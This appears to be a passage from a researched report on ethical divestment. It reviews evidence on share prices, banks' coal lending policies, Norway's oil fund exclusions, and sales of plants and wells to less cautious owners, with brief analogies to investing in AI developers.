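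Berk and van Binsbergen detected no effect on share prices or borrowing costs. Berk gave a slightly different account to Stanford Graduate School of Business. He said that data from the early 2000s to 2020 do show a price change, but that it is about as small as the formula predicts and too small to influence what a company builds.

This test is weak because very little money follows the index. The largest social index fund in the world, run by Vanguard, tracks it and managed only $12 billion, or roughly 0.02% of the US stock market. When a company joins the index, the fund has to buy only a few hundredths of a percent of its shares, so even if prices respond one for one, the price rises by only that percentage. Both theories therefore predict no detectable effect. The result counts against large price effects only if many other investors buy and sell along with the index, for instance because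 they use similar ethical ratings.

Van Binsbergen also told Knowledge at Wharton that if ethical investors drove a dirty company's share price down to a dollar, its chief executive could buy the whole company for almost nothing, and the person who cared least would own it. In that case, divestment would have handed control to a less cautious owner by lowering the share price. But the largest discount in these studies is 15–20%, so a controlling stake would be only that much cheaper. For a company worth $1.5 trillion, half the shares would still cost at least $600 billion.

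### Why a quick test and a slow test can disagree

An event study covers a few days, while Hong and Kacperczyk compared returns over four decades. The two methods can produce opposite results for the same campaign even when both are applied correctly.

If a company's share price typically moves by 2% a day for reasons of its own, this noise adds up to about 3.5% over a three-day event study. Averaging over 50 companies reduces it to about 0.5%, as long as their movements are unrelated, so a researcher could be fairly confident of detecting a fall of 1% or more. If 2% of investors suddenly refused to hold AI companies, the formula implies a fall of about 0.2%, which would be too small to distinguish from the noise. If prices respond one for one, the fall would be 2%, which would be large enough to detect.

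That assumes everybody sells within the same three days and nobody saw it coming. Real campaigns take years, so by the time the fiftieth university announces that it will sell its oil shares, traders may have expected it for months and already priced it in. Researchers also have to subtract the effect of oil prices on oil shares. One university's holding is too small a part of the industry for its sale to move the price much. If shares do fall after an announcement, investors are probably reacting to what they think it signals, such as stricter laws or more sales.

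Long comparisons can detect a discount that built up slowly, but they need a lot of data. In Hong and Kacperczyk's sample, sin stocks returned an average of 0.25 percentage points a month more than comparable shares before the adjustment for known patterns, with a monthly standard deviation of 2.57 points. With a gap of that size and variability, it takes about 35 years of data to distinguish the average from zero. If investors began to avoid AI companies today, a similar effect would not be detectable this way until the 2060s.

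A study's result also depends on its starting date. If a campaign lowers the price of a share that pays $10 a year from $125 to $112.50, existing owners lose 10%, while people who buy afterwards earn 8.9% a year instead of 8%. Someone who held the share throughout would need about 13 years at the higher return to catch up with where they would have been without the campaign. A ten-year study that began before the campaign would therefore find that shunned shares did badly, and one that began after the fall would find that they did well, although the campaign raised the company's cost of capital in both cases.

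Hong and Kacperczyk assumed that investors avoided sin stocks to a similar extent throughout their period. If that is true, this problem disappears, but the one Blitz and Fabozzi raised remains. Over 40 years, companies differ in many ways besides who refuses to own them, and comparing returns can't show which difference investors were paid for.

Together, the share studies provide little evidence that selling shares on the scale seen so far makes it much harder for a company to raise money. They are too weak to rule out a moderate effect from a much larger campaign.

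### What dearer money does to a polluter

If a divestment campaign did raise a company's cost of capital, the company might shrink or reform, as people who divest expect, but it might also cut corners. Hartzmark and Shue (2026), in *Counterproductive Sustainable Investing*, studied how companies' greenhouse gas emissions respond to their financing costs and found that corner-cutting is a real danger.

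In a 2024 draft of the paper, Hartzmark and Shue illustrate the problem with two large US companies. Travelers, an insurer, emitted about 33,000 tons of carbon in 2021, while Martin Marietta, which supplies heavy building materials, emitted about 5.1 million. Ethical funds avoid Martin Marietta and favor Travelers, but eliminating all of Travelers' emissions would save less carbon than a 1% cut at Martin Marietta. Martin Marietta could also become more polluting. Its spending on cleaner methods lowered its emissions per ton of cement from 0.84 tons in 2016 to 0.77 in 2019, and a company struggling to survive the next year might stop making such investments.

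The reasoning depends on when the money comes in. A new kiln costs a lot upfront and pays for itself through years of fuel savings, so it may no longer be worth building when capital becomes more expensive. Running the old kiln harder needs no new capital and brings in cash now, so higher capital costs make it relatively more attractive.

Hartzmark and Shue sorted companies into five groups by their emissions per unit of output. The average company in the dirtiest group emitted 261 times as much as the average company in the cleanest. They then looked at how emissions changed when financing became easier or harder for any reason, because divestment alone would have given them too few cases. For example, a company can raise money more easily when the rest of its industry has good returns, which its own emissions are unlikely to have caused. Another test used changes in investors' demand for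 dividends. When demand is high, companies that pay large dividends can raise money more cheaply, regardless of their emissions.

Across the tests, dirty companies emitted more per unit of output when financing became more expensive and less when it became cheaper. Clean companies' emissions barely changed. Hartzmark and Shue concluded that moving capital from dirty companies to clean ones can make the dirty ones dirtier without making the clean ones noticeably cleaner.

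One objection is that divestment differs from an ordinary rise in interest rates, because a shunned company can win its investors back by cleaning up. Hartzmark and Shue accept that this could work, but they found that ethical funds had done little to reward companies for cleaning up. The funds looked at percentage cuts in emissions, which are easy for a company that emits almost nothing, and they gave clean companies more credit than dirty ones even for the same percentage cut. Funds still avoided dirty companies that had made large cuts. This is a criticism of how funds have divested, and a fund could avoid it by setting clear conditions for buying back in.

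A more basic objection is that Hartzmark and Shue measured emissions per unit of output, which can rise while total emissions fall. If a cement company makes 10% less cement and emits 5% more per ton, its total emissions drop by 5.5%. If it emits 15% more per ton, they rise by 3.5%. Hartzmark and Shue say that a large enough increase in the cost of capital will shrink a company and its total emissions, so their finding is no argument against divestment for someone who wants less cement produced. They also don't claim that ethical investing has done more harm than good overall.

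The harm also depends on how much the cost of capital rises. A company close to bankruptcy may abandon its clean kiln, but one that pays a tenth of a percentage point more for capital may not change anything. If Berk and van Binsbergen are right that divestment barely affects the cost of capital, it also does little of this harm.

An AI developer's spending on testing and security is a bit like a factory's spending on a cleaner kiln, because the money goes out now and the benefits come later or go to other people. A developer short of money might cut this spending first, but it would also buy fewer chips and train smaller models. Greenhouse gas data can't show which effect would be larger.

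### Banks that stopped financing coal

Hong and Kacperczyk found that sin companies rely more on debt than similar companies do. They had predicted this because lending attracts less public attention than owning shares, so a company that shareholders avoid can borrow from its bank instead. This became harder for coal companies from the mid-2010s, when many of their banks began refusing to lend to them.

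*Measurement and effects of bank exit policies* (Green and Vallee, 2025) examines the effects of banks' coal policies. A 2024 draft describes 82 banks that published 126 such policies between 2014 and 2021. Banks with these policies had previously provided 60% of the coal industry's debt financing. Green and Vallee matched the policies to about 7,000 loans to, and 13,000 bonds issued by, 486 coal companies that together produced three quarters of the world's coal.

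The policies varied widely. MUFG, a Japanese bank, stopped financing new coal power plants and mountaintop-removal mines, but allowed most other coal business. Barclays, a British bank, also stopped financing new and expanded mines for power-station coal, and began to phase out lending to companies that depend on coal, starting in 2020 with those that got more than half their revenue from it. That limit falls to 10% in 2030. Green and Vallee scored each policy by the share of a standard list of coal deals that it forbids. At its strictest, MUFG's policy scored 0.14 and Barclays' scored 0.93.

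Green and Vallee then worked out how exposed each coal company was to the policies, using the banks it had dealt with between 2009 and 2013. The policies did not exist then, so companies could not have chosen their banks with them in mind. A company that had raised half its money through Barclays and half through a bank without a policy would eventually have an exposure of about 0.47. With MUFG in place of Barclays, it would be 0.07. Green and Vallee compared companies in the same country and year so that a national coal tax or a fall in the local price of gas would not distort the result. They also allowed for differences in company size.

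An increase of one standard deviation in exposure reduced a company's borrowing by about 20% a year. The effect was larger for small companies, mining companies and those that did little besides coal. More exposed companies also had less long-term debt and owned fewer assets. The finance chief of Whitehaven Coal, an Australian producer, said in 2020 that "our banking relationships are strong", but by 2023 he was saying that outside funding was increasingly difficult to attract.

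After 2015, power plants whose owners had one standard deviation of exposure were also 41% more likely to close in any given year than plants whose owners had none. If 20 plants in 1,000 would otherwise close in a year, about 28 would close at that level of exposure. Exposure did not predict closures before 2015, which suggests that the difference was not just due to exposed companies owning old or unprofitable plants. Emissions also fell at exposed plants that stayed open, probably because they ran less.

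This is compatible with what Hartzmark and Shue found, though it may look like the opposite. A plant that runs half as often emits less in total, even if it emits slightly more per unit of electricity.

Green and Vallee's 2024 draft estimated that the policies had prevented about one gigaton of emissions, and the published version lowered this to 0.62 gigatons. The draft's estimate left out emissions from whatever replaced the coal power, so Green and Vallee suggested halving it. They also projected the closures to 2050 and found that existing policies would deliver about 12% of the cut in coal-power emissions needed to keep warming below 2°C. World coal production was still growing when they wrote.

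Green and Vallee's borrowing result calls for some caution. Five banks account for most of its statistical weight, so anything unusual about their customers could affect it a lot. Banks may also have found it easiest to adopt strict policies when their coal customers were already in decline. Green and Vallee looked for signs of this and found none. Borrowing by the more exposed companies had not been falling before the policies, and strict banks lent less than lenient ones to the same company in the same year. The second finding is more convincing, since a company that needed less money would have no reason to reduce its borrowing mainly from strict banks.

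### Did other lenders step in?

Green and Vallee found no sign that the exposed companies had formed new relationships with banks that still financed coal, or that they had sold more shares to replace the lost loans. They could not fully rule out that existing lenders without coal policies had taken larger shares of later loans, because the data often omit how much each bank contributed. But the companies' total borrowing fell, so those lenders could not have replaced all the missing money.

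Earlier, narrower policies had no such effect. Haushalter, Henry and Iliev (2023) studied banks that promised to limit lending to companies that mine coal by removing mountaintops. On average, neither lending nor mining changed much. Larger banks, banks under media pressure and banks in the affected states were more likely to cut their loans. Haushalter and his colleagues suspected that banks had announced the policies under pressure and to look greener. The mining companies had little need for new lenders because most of their existing banks kept lending to them.

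Green and Vallee cite research by Sachdeva and colleagues on Operation Choke Point, a US government campaign that pushed banks to drop customers in businesses such as payday lending. The affected companies found new lenders to replace all the credit they had lost. Green and Vallee attribute the difference from coal to the number of banks involved, since only a small set of banks left those companies, whereas banks that had provided most of coal's debt adopted policies against it.

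Vague promises also seem to do little. Green and Vallee mention a study in which banks with broad climate commitments cut their lending to polluters no more than other banks did. In another, banks that signed up to science-based climate targets changed who could borrow, but the polluters' emissions stayed the same. Benoit Jamet and colleagues studied 111 banks in 31 countries and concluded that most coal policies were partial and that coal companies still received a lot of money. These findings fit with Green and Vallee's, because a policy like MUFG's forbids so little that a coal company can keep borrowing from the same bank.

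### Why a refused loan can hurt more than a sold share

Unlike a sale of existing shares, a refused loan leaves the company short of money until it finds another lender. Loans also come due, which shares do not, so a coal company that borrowed for seven years has to repay or refinance in the seventh.

Replacing a bank is harder than replacing a shareholder. Anyone with a brokerage account can buy a listed share at the market price, and a company's listed shares are interchangeable. Before lending to a power plant, a new bank has to study the plant, its contracts and its owner, which the old bank already knows. The new bank may also wonder why the old one left. Many lenders work only in certain countries or industries. Berk and van Binsbergen's formula omits these obstacles because it describes investors who can easily swap one company's shares for another's.

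Coal was an especially good target because mines and power plants are expensive to build, rely largely on borrowed money, and take decades to pay back. An AI developer that could pay for its data centres with money from customers or by selling new shares would be hurt much less if banks refused to lend to it.

A bank that stops lending to an AI developer gives up no shareholder votes, but it loses the chance to attach safety conditions to its loans, and a replacement lender might not require any.

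## Who holds the shares after ethical investors sell

Mark van Baal, founder of the shareholder activist group Follow This, told Gas Outlook that after divestment "shares come into the hands of less responsible shareholders." Shareholder registers and fund holdings databases give some evidence of who the new holders are. There is less evidence on whether they are less responsible than the sellers, and very little on whether companies behave worse because of them.

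### Companies that Norway's oil fund excluded

The most detailed evidence comes from Norway's Government Pension Fund Global, which invests the country's oil revenue and owns more than 1% of the world's listed shares. From 2004, a Council on Ethics recommended excluding companies for their products (tobacco, coal power, cluster munitions) or their conduct (severe environmental damage, for example). The fund usually sold its shares before announcing the exclusion and its reasons, so researchers know roughly when a large ethical investor left and why.

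*Corporate Ethical Behaviours and Equity Value* (Atta-Darkua, 2017) compared the owners of 53 excluded companies before and after their exclusion was announced. The last row of this table is the shares left after subtracting those held by all the institutions in the database.

| Average share of the company held by | Quarter before the announcement | Four quarters after it |
|---|---|---|
| Pension funds and endowments | 2.30% | 1.82% |
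| Other institutions | 38.74% | 38.71% |
| Everyone else | 58.96% | 59.47% |

Pension funds and endowments, which often answer to people with ethical concerns, cut their holdings by about a fifth, which was only about half a percent of the average company's shares. Other institutions, taken together, bought almost nothing. The shares went to everyone else, a group that includes founders, private individuals, other businesses and any fund missing from the database. Atta-Darkua concluded that investors who are sensitive to ethics had sold to investors who are not, but the data don't identify the buyers or their views.

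Atta-Darkua found a clearer pattern within mutual funds. Four quarters after the announcement, these funds owned 16% more shares in the excluded companies than before it. The increase was only 3% for growth funds, but 26% for index funds and 35% for funds that look for high dividends. Index funds have no choice about what they hold, and dividend funds have a financial reason to buy tobacco companies, so both plausibly buy without regard to ethics. However, Atta-Darkua did not compare the excluded companies with similar ones that the Norwegian fund had kept. Index funds were taking in a lot of money in those years and would have bought more shares in most companies anyway.

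Other studies found different buyers. According to *Can Publicly Disclosed Ethical Exclusions Change Ownership Structures and Firm Behavior?*, the investors that sold after the Norwegian fund did were, in the short term, mostly other sovereign wealth funds, while banks and trusts tended to buy. *The market power of ESG index providers* (Barontini and Gioja, 2025) studied companies removed from an ESG index. Institutions reduced their holdings, while strategic investors, who typically hold a stake for business reasons, sold before the index changed and bought again afterward. That would fit the last row of the table, but a strategic investor may care about the company's conduct more or less than a pension fund does.

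A quick recovery in share prices after an exclusion would be consistent with indifferent investors buying the shares at a discount. Atta-Darkua found that excluded companies lost about 1.1% of their value around the announcement and regained it within two weeks, but *Three Essays in Asset Management* (Atta-Darkua, 2019) reported that the fall did not reverse in the short term. Al Ayoubi and Enjolras studied 149 companies excluded between 2006 and 2018 and found a permanent fall for those that had breached ethical norms, whereas *The stock market and corporate consequences of ethical exclusions* (Berle, He and Ødegaard, 2025) found no lasting fall. Because these findings conflict, share prices provide little evidence about who was buying.

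### How excluded companies behaved afterwards

If less cautious owners had eased the pressure on these companies, the companies should have behaved worse. No study of the Norwegian exclusions reports that their conduct worsened on average.

*Can Publicly Disclosed Ethical Exclusions Change Ownership Structures and Firm Behavior?* found that excluded companies' ESG performance, sales and debt did not change on average. When an exclusion prompted many other investors to leave too, ESG performance improved in the short term. The larger exodus may not have caused the improvement, because a scandal can both drive investors away and give a company reason to reform.

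Chowdhury, Otchere and Uddin are more optimistic in *Are exclusions by large public investors effective in changing the behavior*. They studied 156 excluded companies and found that after exclusion, the companies' carbon ratio fell, their ESG scores rose, and they spent more on equipment and research. The changes were larger after 2015, when many companies were under pressure to cut emissions whether or not Norway had excluded them. They say the result holds after controlling for industry, but it is hard to rule out entirely that this wider pressure explains it. They also mention hedge funds that buy excluded shares cheaply and so remove the company's need to improve, but they call the evidence for this anecdotal.

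Berle and colleagues used a stricter test and found that only 14% of excluded companies changed enough for the fund to lift the exclusion. The two results are compatible, because a cigarette maker can cut its emissions and raise its ESG score while still making cigarettes. Of the 116 exclusions in Atta-Darkua's study of share prices, 84 were because of the company's products.

Berle and colleagues found that excluded companies returned about 5% a year more than their risk would predict, and that the extra return vanished once the fund lifted the exclusion. If exclusion had raised the cost of capital by that much, most companies would have had a strong reason to reform, which would make the 14% figure surprising. But Berle and colleagues found no evidence that the fund's decisions caused the extra return, so managers may have had little to gain from reforming.

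None of these studies links a particular buyer to a particular company decision. The average effect could also be zero because a few companies got worse under indifferent owners and a few others improved out of embarrassment.

### Oil companies and the rise of index funds

Fossil fuel companies have faced a much larger campaign, with more than 1,600 institutions publicly committed to divest. Trouvé and Naef (2025), in *Divestment From Fossil Fuels*, searched ownership records for 312 companies between 2004 and 2021 for actual sales. They found, for example, that 16 Catholic investors gave up 128 holdings in the quarter after Pope Francis's 2015 encyclical on the environment. Ireland's state investment fund appears to have dropped all 143 of its positions in late 2016, and 84% of the publicly owned British pension funds in the data had divested.

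Among large investors in general, however, Trouvé and Naef found that lasting exits were very rare. The records also overstate exits, because a holding can disappear from them when it becomes too small to report. Most investors who sold did so when oil prices fell, and many later bought back in. Whoever buys an oil share is therefore usually buying it from another investor who cares about the oil price.

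Some of these companies are also majority-owned by a state, which would keep control no matter how other investors traded their shares. Saudi Arabia owns over 94% of Saudi Aramco, and Norway owns 69% of the oil company Equinor.

Whyte's *Beyond Divestment* traces shareholdings in BP and Shell, neither of which has a majority owner, for seven years from the Paris climate agreement of December 2015. The 20 largest shareholders added 777 million BP shares and 577 million Shell shares, which took their combined stakes to 38% of BP and 35% of Shell. Over the same period, 47% of BP's shareholders and 54% of Shell's reduced their stakes, according to Queen Mary University of London's *New report reveals BP and Shell divestment by small investors*. Few of them were abandoning oil, since more than a quarter of the 20 biggest sellers of either company bought more shares in the other, and only 60 institutions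 worldwide sold all their shares in both, according to City AM's *The campaign to divest from BP and Shell isn’t working. Here’s why*.

City AM adds that asset managers like BlackRock and Vanguard, which run large index funds, promptly bought the divested shares. This is misleading, because an index fund doesn't buy shares in response to a sale. Suppose a fund owns 5% of every company in its index, and a university sells its 0.1% of BP to someone who has decided to own more BP. BP has as many shares as before, so the fund still needs 5% of them and buys nothing. It buys BP shares when savers give it more money, along with shares in every other company in the index. Over seven years the share register shows universities leaving and BlackRock's holding growing, but that holding would have grown without the campaign.

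Klement's *What happens when you divest* lists Norges Bank, the central bank that manages Norway's sovereign wealth fund, among the biggest holders that raised their stakes in BP and Shell. The fund has an ethics council and had excluded coal companies, but not these two. A British pension fund that sold its Shell shares for ethical reasons may, in effect, have sold them to another investor that applies ethical rules.

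The growth of large asset managers has concentrated votes. Across twelve of the largest listed oil and gas companies, the average number of investors needed to form a majority fell from 37 to 30 after 2015, according to Byline Times (2025). BlackRock, Vanguard and State Street together hold more than 18% of the shares, according to Queen Mary University of London's *BlackRock, Vanguard and State Street are the real power*. Whyte, a co-author of the report behind both figures, calls this concentration the real driving force behind the companies' push for more oil and gas. The ownership figures can't support that claim. The managers grew in the same years that the companies retreated from their climate promises, but oil and gas prices also soared in 2022, which made drilling more attractive whoever held the shares.

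Elliott Management is a better example of a buyer that may have changed company policy. The activist hedge fund built a stake of about 5% in BP and wanted it to spend less on renewable energy. In February 2025 BP cut its planned low-carbon investment and raised spending on oil and gas. This does not show that divestment caused the change, because BP had begun to weaken its climate targets two years earlier and Elliott could have bought its shares from anyone.

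### A tenth of a cigarette company

The billionaire Kenneth Dart is an example of a single wealthy buyer of tobacco shares. Spring Mountain Investments, a Cayman Islands firm he controls, appears as a large holder in British American Tobacco's *TR-1* (2020), a form that British companies publish when a big shareholding changes. By 24 March 2025 the firm held 10.47% of the votes, or about 231 million, according to FilingReader's *British American Tobacco* (2025). The stake had fallen to 5.25% by mid-May, as British American Tobacco (2025) disclosed, and to 4.98% by 25 September, according to the company's *Holding(s) in Company* (2025).

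Dart is a reasonable example of a buyer who is less troubled by cigarettes than the investors who avoid tobacco, since Dart presumably would not otherwise have bought a tenth of a cigarette company. The filings don't name the sellers, though, and the Norwegian fund had left the industry about a decade before the 2020 filing.

There is no comparable evidence that Dart changed the company. The form records how many votes a holder has, not what the holder wants, and in May 2025 the space for additional information contained only "N/A". It is also hard to say what a less cautious owner would have asked for, because the company was already selling as many cigarettes as it could. An AI developer has more precautions left to abandon, so an indifferent owner with a tenth of the votes might have more effect there. Dart also gave up more than half of his stake within six months, which shows that a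 concentration of votes can be temporary.

### Do buyers and sellers vote differently?

The most direct test would compare how investors who sold a company's shares for ethical reasons and those who bought them had voted on the same social and environmental proposals. Nobody appears to have done this. Atta-Darkua tracked holdings but not votes, and Trouvé and Naef deliberately excluded shareholder engagement.

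Research on the likely sellers suggests that companies may not lose much pressure when these investors sell. Heath, Macciocchi and colleagues (2022), in *Does Socially Responsible Investing Change Firm Behavior?*, found that socially responsible funds pick companies that pollute less and treat workers better, but do not significantly change them. The funds also made little use of shareholder proposals. By contrast, *Investor Tastes, Corporate Behavior and Stock Returns* found that companies tend to improve their social responsibility scores after responsible institutions buy in, but those institutions may have chosen companies that were already about to improve. Heath and colleagues' result deserves more weight because they addressed this problem by also studying a change in responsible funds' money that the companies had not caused, and still found no effect.

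The likely buyers sometimes vote for such proposals too. In 2017 BlackRock and the Church Commissioners, who manage the Church of England's endowment, both backed a proposal that ExxonMobil report on climate change every year, which its board opposed. The Church Commissioners later sold their oil shares. If they had sold them to BlackRock before the vote, the result would have been the same. A sale to BlackRock might change the result of a similar vote now, because BlackRock has supported far fewer environmental proposals in recent years. Byline Times describes lawsuits in which Republican-led states accuse BlackRock, Vanguard and State Street of promoting a "destructive, politicised environmental agenda". The lawsuits give all three a reason to be careful about supporting such proposals.

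Selling the shares would rarely change the result of a vote, even if every buyer voted the opposite way from the seller. The Norwegian fund owned 1.5% of an excluded company on average, according to Berle and colleagues. If everyone votes, and the fund's shares all go to people who oppose a safety proposal the fund would have supported, a proposal that would have received 30% of the votes receives 28.5%. The sale changes the outcome only if support would otherwise have been between 50% and 51.5%.

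Norway has since stopped excluding companies on the Council's advice. According to the Norwegian government, under interim rules the Council passes what it learns to Norges Bank, which decides how to raise it with the companies as a shareholder. NHH's *Norges Bank could take on greater responsibility for Oil Fund ethics* (2026) reports that in October 2026 an expert committee recommended giving the bank more responsibility for following up with companies. Parliament has not yet settled the permanent rules. In *Belønner vi bølla i det Hvite hus?*, an opinion piece in a Norwegian engineering magazine, Schjerva (2026) warns that large technology companies such as Google and Microsoft may in practice be largely protected from exclusion. If so, Norway's oil fund, which has supplied most of the evidence on ethical selling, is unlikely to supply any on selling AI companies.

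## What happens when a whole mine, well or factory is sold

When a company sells a whole factory, the buyer immediately takes over decisions about how hard to run it, what to spend on filters and when to close it. An investor's sale of a minority stake may not change who controls the company. If harm follows when control passes to less cautious owners, it should be easiest to see in sales of whole mines, wells or factories.

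### Polluting factories

In *Sustainability or Greenwashing*, Duchin, Gao and Xu (2025) studied 888 deals between 2000 and 2020 in which companies sold 1,105 US plants that release toxic chemicals. In each deal, the buyer ended up with more than half of the business. These plants must report to the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) how much of each listed chemical they release every year, so the researchers could compare each plant's releases of each chemical under both owners.

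They compared the change at each sold plant with the change over the same years at unsold plants. If releases fell from 1,000 pounds to 900 at both, for example, the sale would have made no difference. Relative to unsold plants, neither total releases nor releases per unit of output changed detectably after a sale, and the new owners recycled and treated about as much waste as the old ones. The sellers' and buyers' other plants didn't get cleaner either. The sold plants survived as long as similar unsold ones, so the sellers were not just getting rid of factories that were about to close.

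The buyers were under less pressure to be clean than the sellers. They were 7.9 percentage points more likely to be private companies, 5.1 points less likely to have an ESG rating, almost 6 points more likely to have their headquarters in a county that voted Republican, and less likely to have had a recent environmental scandal. But the gaps are modest. These four signs of weak pressure average about 65% for buyers and about 58% for sellers, and in many deals both companies were under little pressure.

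There is also little evidence that the sellers had been especially cautious owners. Companies were most likely to sell plants in the dirtiest quarter, and bad publicity about the environment roughly doubled the chance that a company would sell a polluting plant in the same year or the next. Sellers also benefited. Their ESG ratings rose by about a fifth of a standard deviation, and the EPA became 4 to 8 percentage points less likely to take action against them. On calls with investors, sellers' managers talked more about how green the company had become. When a company announced the sale of one of the dirtiest plants, its share price rose by 3 to 4 percentage points more than when it sold one of the cleanest.

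Many sellers could still use the plant after selling it. Buyers were often their suppliers, customers or joint-venture partners, as when Goodyear sold its North American Dunlop tyre business to its partner Sumitomo Rubber in 2015. Duchin and colleagues regard such sales as closer to greenwashing than to cutting pollution.

The same result counts against the fear that a less closely watched buyer will pollute more. But it is an average, and the test is better at detecting changes at big polluters than at ordinary plants, because a few plants release far more than the rest. The mean release of a chemical is 16,893 pounds a year, while the median is 483. Duchin and colleagues calculate that they could have detected an effect of 2–3% of a standard deviation. The standard deviation can't be smaller than the gap between the mean and the median, so it is at least 16,400 pounds. An effect of 3% would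 then be at least 490 pounds a year, which is more than the median release.

*Out of sight, out of mind* (Berg, Ma and Streitz, 2023) found that large emitters cut their greenhouse gas emissions by 11–15% after the 2015 Paris climate agreement, relative to listed companies that attract less attention, mostly by selling polluting assets. A later version estimated that such sales had moved 369 million tonnes of emissions to new owners, largely from Europe to the rest of the world. The estimate doesn't show whether those emissions grew after the sale.

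### Oil fields, and wells that nobody plugs

Environmental groups have worried most about oil and gas. *Transferred Emissions*, a report by Malek, Baxter and colleagues for the Environmental Defense Fund, looked at 2,995 deals between 2017 and 2021. In 886 of them a listed company sold to a private one, while 541 went the other way. In 298 deals, a company that had promised to limit flaring (burning off the gas that comes up with oil) sold to one that had not. The share of deals in which the buyer had weaker climate commitments than the seller rose from about 10% in 2018 to 15% in 2021.

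The trend is less dramatic than it looks, because in the vast majority of deals neither the buyer nor the seller had made any commitments. Malek and colleagues also classified companies by the promises they had made by early 2022, so a company that sold a field in 2017 and made its first promise in 2021 counts as a committed seller. Promises don't guarantee careful operation, so they also examined what happened at the sites after three of the sales.

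The Umuechem field in Nigeria is their best example. Satellites detected almost no routine flaring there from 2013 until Shell, TotalEnergies and Eni sold the field in January 2021. Under the new owner, Trans-Niger Oil & Gas, flaring has stayed around 4.1 million cubic feet a week.

In the second example, Malek and colleagues' own figures show that flaring stayed about the same after Oasis Petroleum sold its wells in the Delaware Basin in Texas, although they present the sale as one that led to "significantly higher flaring". Oasis had been burning 11.7% of its gas there, the worst rate among comparable producers. The buyer, Percussion, continued at about that rate, while the average for the basin fell from 1.5% to 0.93%. Oasis might have reduced its flaring as its neighbours did if it had kept the wells, but its record gives little reason to assume so.

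In the third deal, Apache sold about 2,100 wells in West Texas, 859 of them inactive, to a small company called Slant Operating. An old well has to be plugged, usually with cement, or it can leak methane and foul groundwater. Slant had plugged about seven wells a year over the previous ten years, and at that pace it would need 120 years to plug the inactive wells it bought. Apache had been plugging 169 a year in the region. At that rate it could have plugged all 859, plus the 1,500 inactive wells it kept, in about 14 years. Slant may speed up now that it has so many more wells, but it had plugged only two of them when Malek and colleagues wrote.

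Malek and colleagues chose all three cases from deals they had already classed as risky, and say the cases are not representative. For the old wells, at least, a much larger study found a similar pattern. Sarah Armitage, Judson Boomhower and Catherine Hausman followed hundreds of thousands of wells in California, Colorado, Pennsylvania and Texas from 1992 to 2023. According to the National Bureau of Economic Research's summary, *Asset Transfers and End-of-Life Management of Oil and Gas Wells* (2026), idle wells that had changed hands were 5 percentage points less likely to have been plugged five years later. Wells that large companies sold to small ones were about 9 points less likely to have been plugged than wells that large companies kept. The wells that changed hands produced about as much oil and gas as the others, so the new owners differed mainly in how they treated wells at the end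 of their lives.

One likely reason is that a small company can escape cleanup bills through bankruptcy. Plugging a well typically costs between $20,000 and $180,000 and brings in nothing. Suppose 100 idle wells would cost $50,000 each to plug. A large oil company can't easily escape the $5 million bill, but a small company with only $1 million in assets can go bankrupt, lose the $1 million and leave the public to pay the other $4 million. The wells are therefore a smaller burden to the small company, so both sides can gain from a sale. Armitage and her colleagues also consider the more innocent explanation that small companies have lower running costs and can keep a poor well going at a profit. Wells that went to small companies were indeed more likely to remain in production. Both explanations are probably true.

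This is the best evidence in these studies that selling to a less cautious owner does harm. Factories may have been different for two reasons. Duchin and colleagues found that the buyers of factories were, on average, less likely to default than the sellers. The EPA also tracks a factory's releases every year, while the owner is still in business and able to pay a fine. The bill for an oil well comes at the end of the well's life, when the owner may have disappeared. Careless buyers seem to do the most damage when the cost of caution comes late and they can avoid paying it.

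### When the buyer is a private equity firm

Private equity firms buy whole companies, often with a lot of borrowed money, and usually aim to sell them at a profit within several years. The evidence on how cautious they are as owners is mixed, although many critics expect them to be the least cautious of all.

Bai and Wu (2026), in *Private Equity and Gas Emissions*, matched 102 US fossil fuel power plants that private equity firms had bought with similar plants that the firms had not bought. After the buyouts, the plants emitted 4.2% less carbon dioxide per unit of electricity. Nearly all of the reduction came from burning less fuel, which also saves money. Spending on pollution control did not change significantly. Other kinds of takeover had no such effect on efficiency or emissions.

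The buyer's values did make a difference. Under private equity firms that had said they cared about ESG, carbon dioxide per unit of electricity fell about three times as much as the 2.7% under other private equity firms. The ESG firms' plants also emitted 16.6% less nitrogen oxides, which damage the lungs, for the same amount of fuel. An owner who cares only about profit will make a plant more efficient to save fuel, but may need another reason to pay for pollution controls.

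The law can provide that reason. Bellon (2022), in *Does Private Equity Ownership Make Firms Cleaner?*, studied the chemicals that companies pumped into 166,279 US oil and gas wells to crack the rock. In states that enforced environmental rules strictly, where pollution was likely to be expensive, private equity ownership reduced the use of toxic chemicals by about 25%. Between 2016 and 2018, a court and then the Trump administration removed the threat of new federal rules on Native American reservations and federal land. On that land, companies owned by private equity firms increased their use of toxic chemicals by about 40% relative to their wells elsewhere.

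Bellon also looked at contracts in which a private equity firm paid for drilling in return for a share of the proceeds, but had no say over the company's managers. In the strict states, these deals did not reduce pollution, so private equity money without control made no difference to how the company behaved.

Private companies do not always pollute more than listed ones. Shive and Forster (2020), in *Corporate Governance and Pollution Externalities of Public and Private Firms*, found that independent private companies in the United States were less likely to pollute than similar listed ones, while companies backed by private equity were no different from listed ones. Malek and colleagues counted every sale from a listed company to a private one as a climate risk because private companies disclose less, but less disclosure does not necessarily mean more pollution.

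An owner may sell a plant it would otherwise have closed, and then the choice of buyer matters less than the fact that the plant keeps running. Andonov and Rauh (2024), in *The Shifting Finance of Electricity Generation*, found that listed American utilities tended to close their old coal plants rather than sell them, and that the plants they sold were mainly newer ones that burned gas. Private equity firms closed plants at about the same rate as the utilities. Foreign companies closed them at half that rate, but matching it would have meant only 1.4 more closures a year nationwide.

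### Two decisions about coal

In 2021 the large mining group Anglo American separated its South African mines for thermal coal, the kind that power stations burn, into a new company, Thungela. Glencore, another large mining group, had also planned to split off its coal business, but decided in 2024 to keep it.

Anglo American (2021) explained that its shareholders had different views on thermal coal and that the separation would let each of them act on their own view. It gave them one share in the new company, Thungela, for every ten Anglo shares they held, instead of selling the mines. When Thungela was listed in Johannesburg and London on 7 June 2021, the mines had almost the same owners as before, except that plans for employees and local communities held 10%. But Thungela had its own board, and any investor whose rules forbade coal could now sell their Thungela shares and keep their Anglo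 shares.

Anglo also helped finance Thungela, whose business was almost entirely thermal coal, as part of its own exit from the fuel. It gave Thungela 2.5 billion rand (about $170 million) in cash, promised more if coal prices fell too far, and agreed to market its coal for three years. Mark Cutifani, Anglo's chief executive, was confident that Thungela would be "a responsible steward" of the mines. He also argued that both businesses would do better with their own access to capital.

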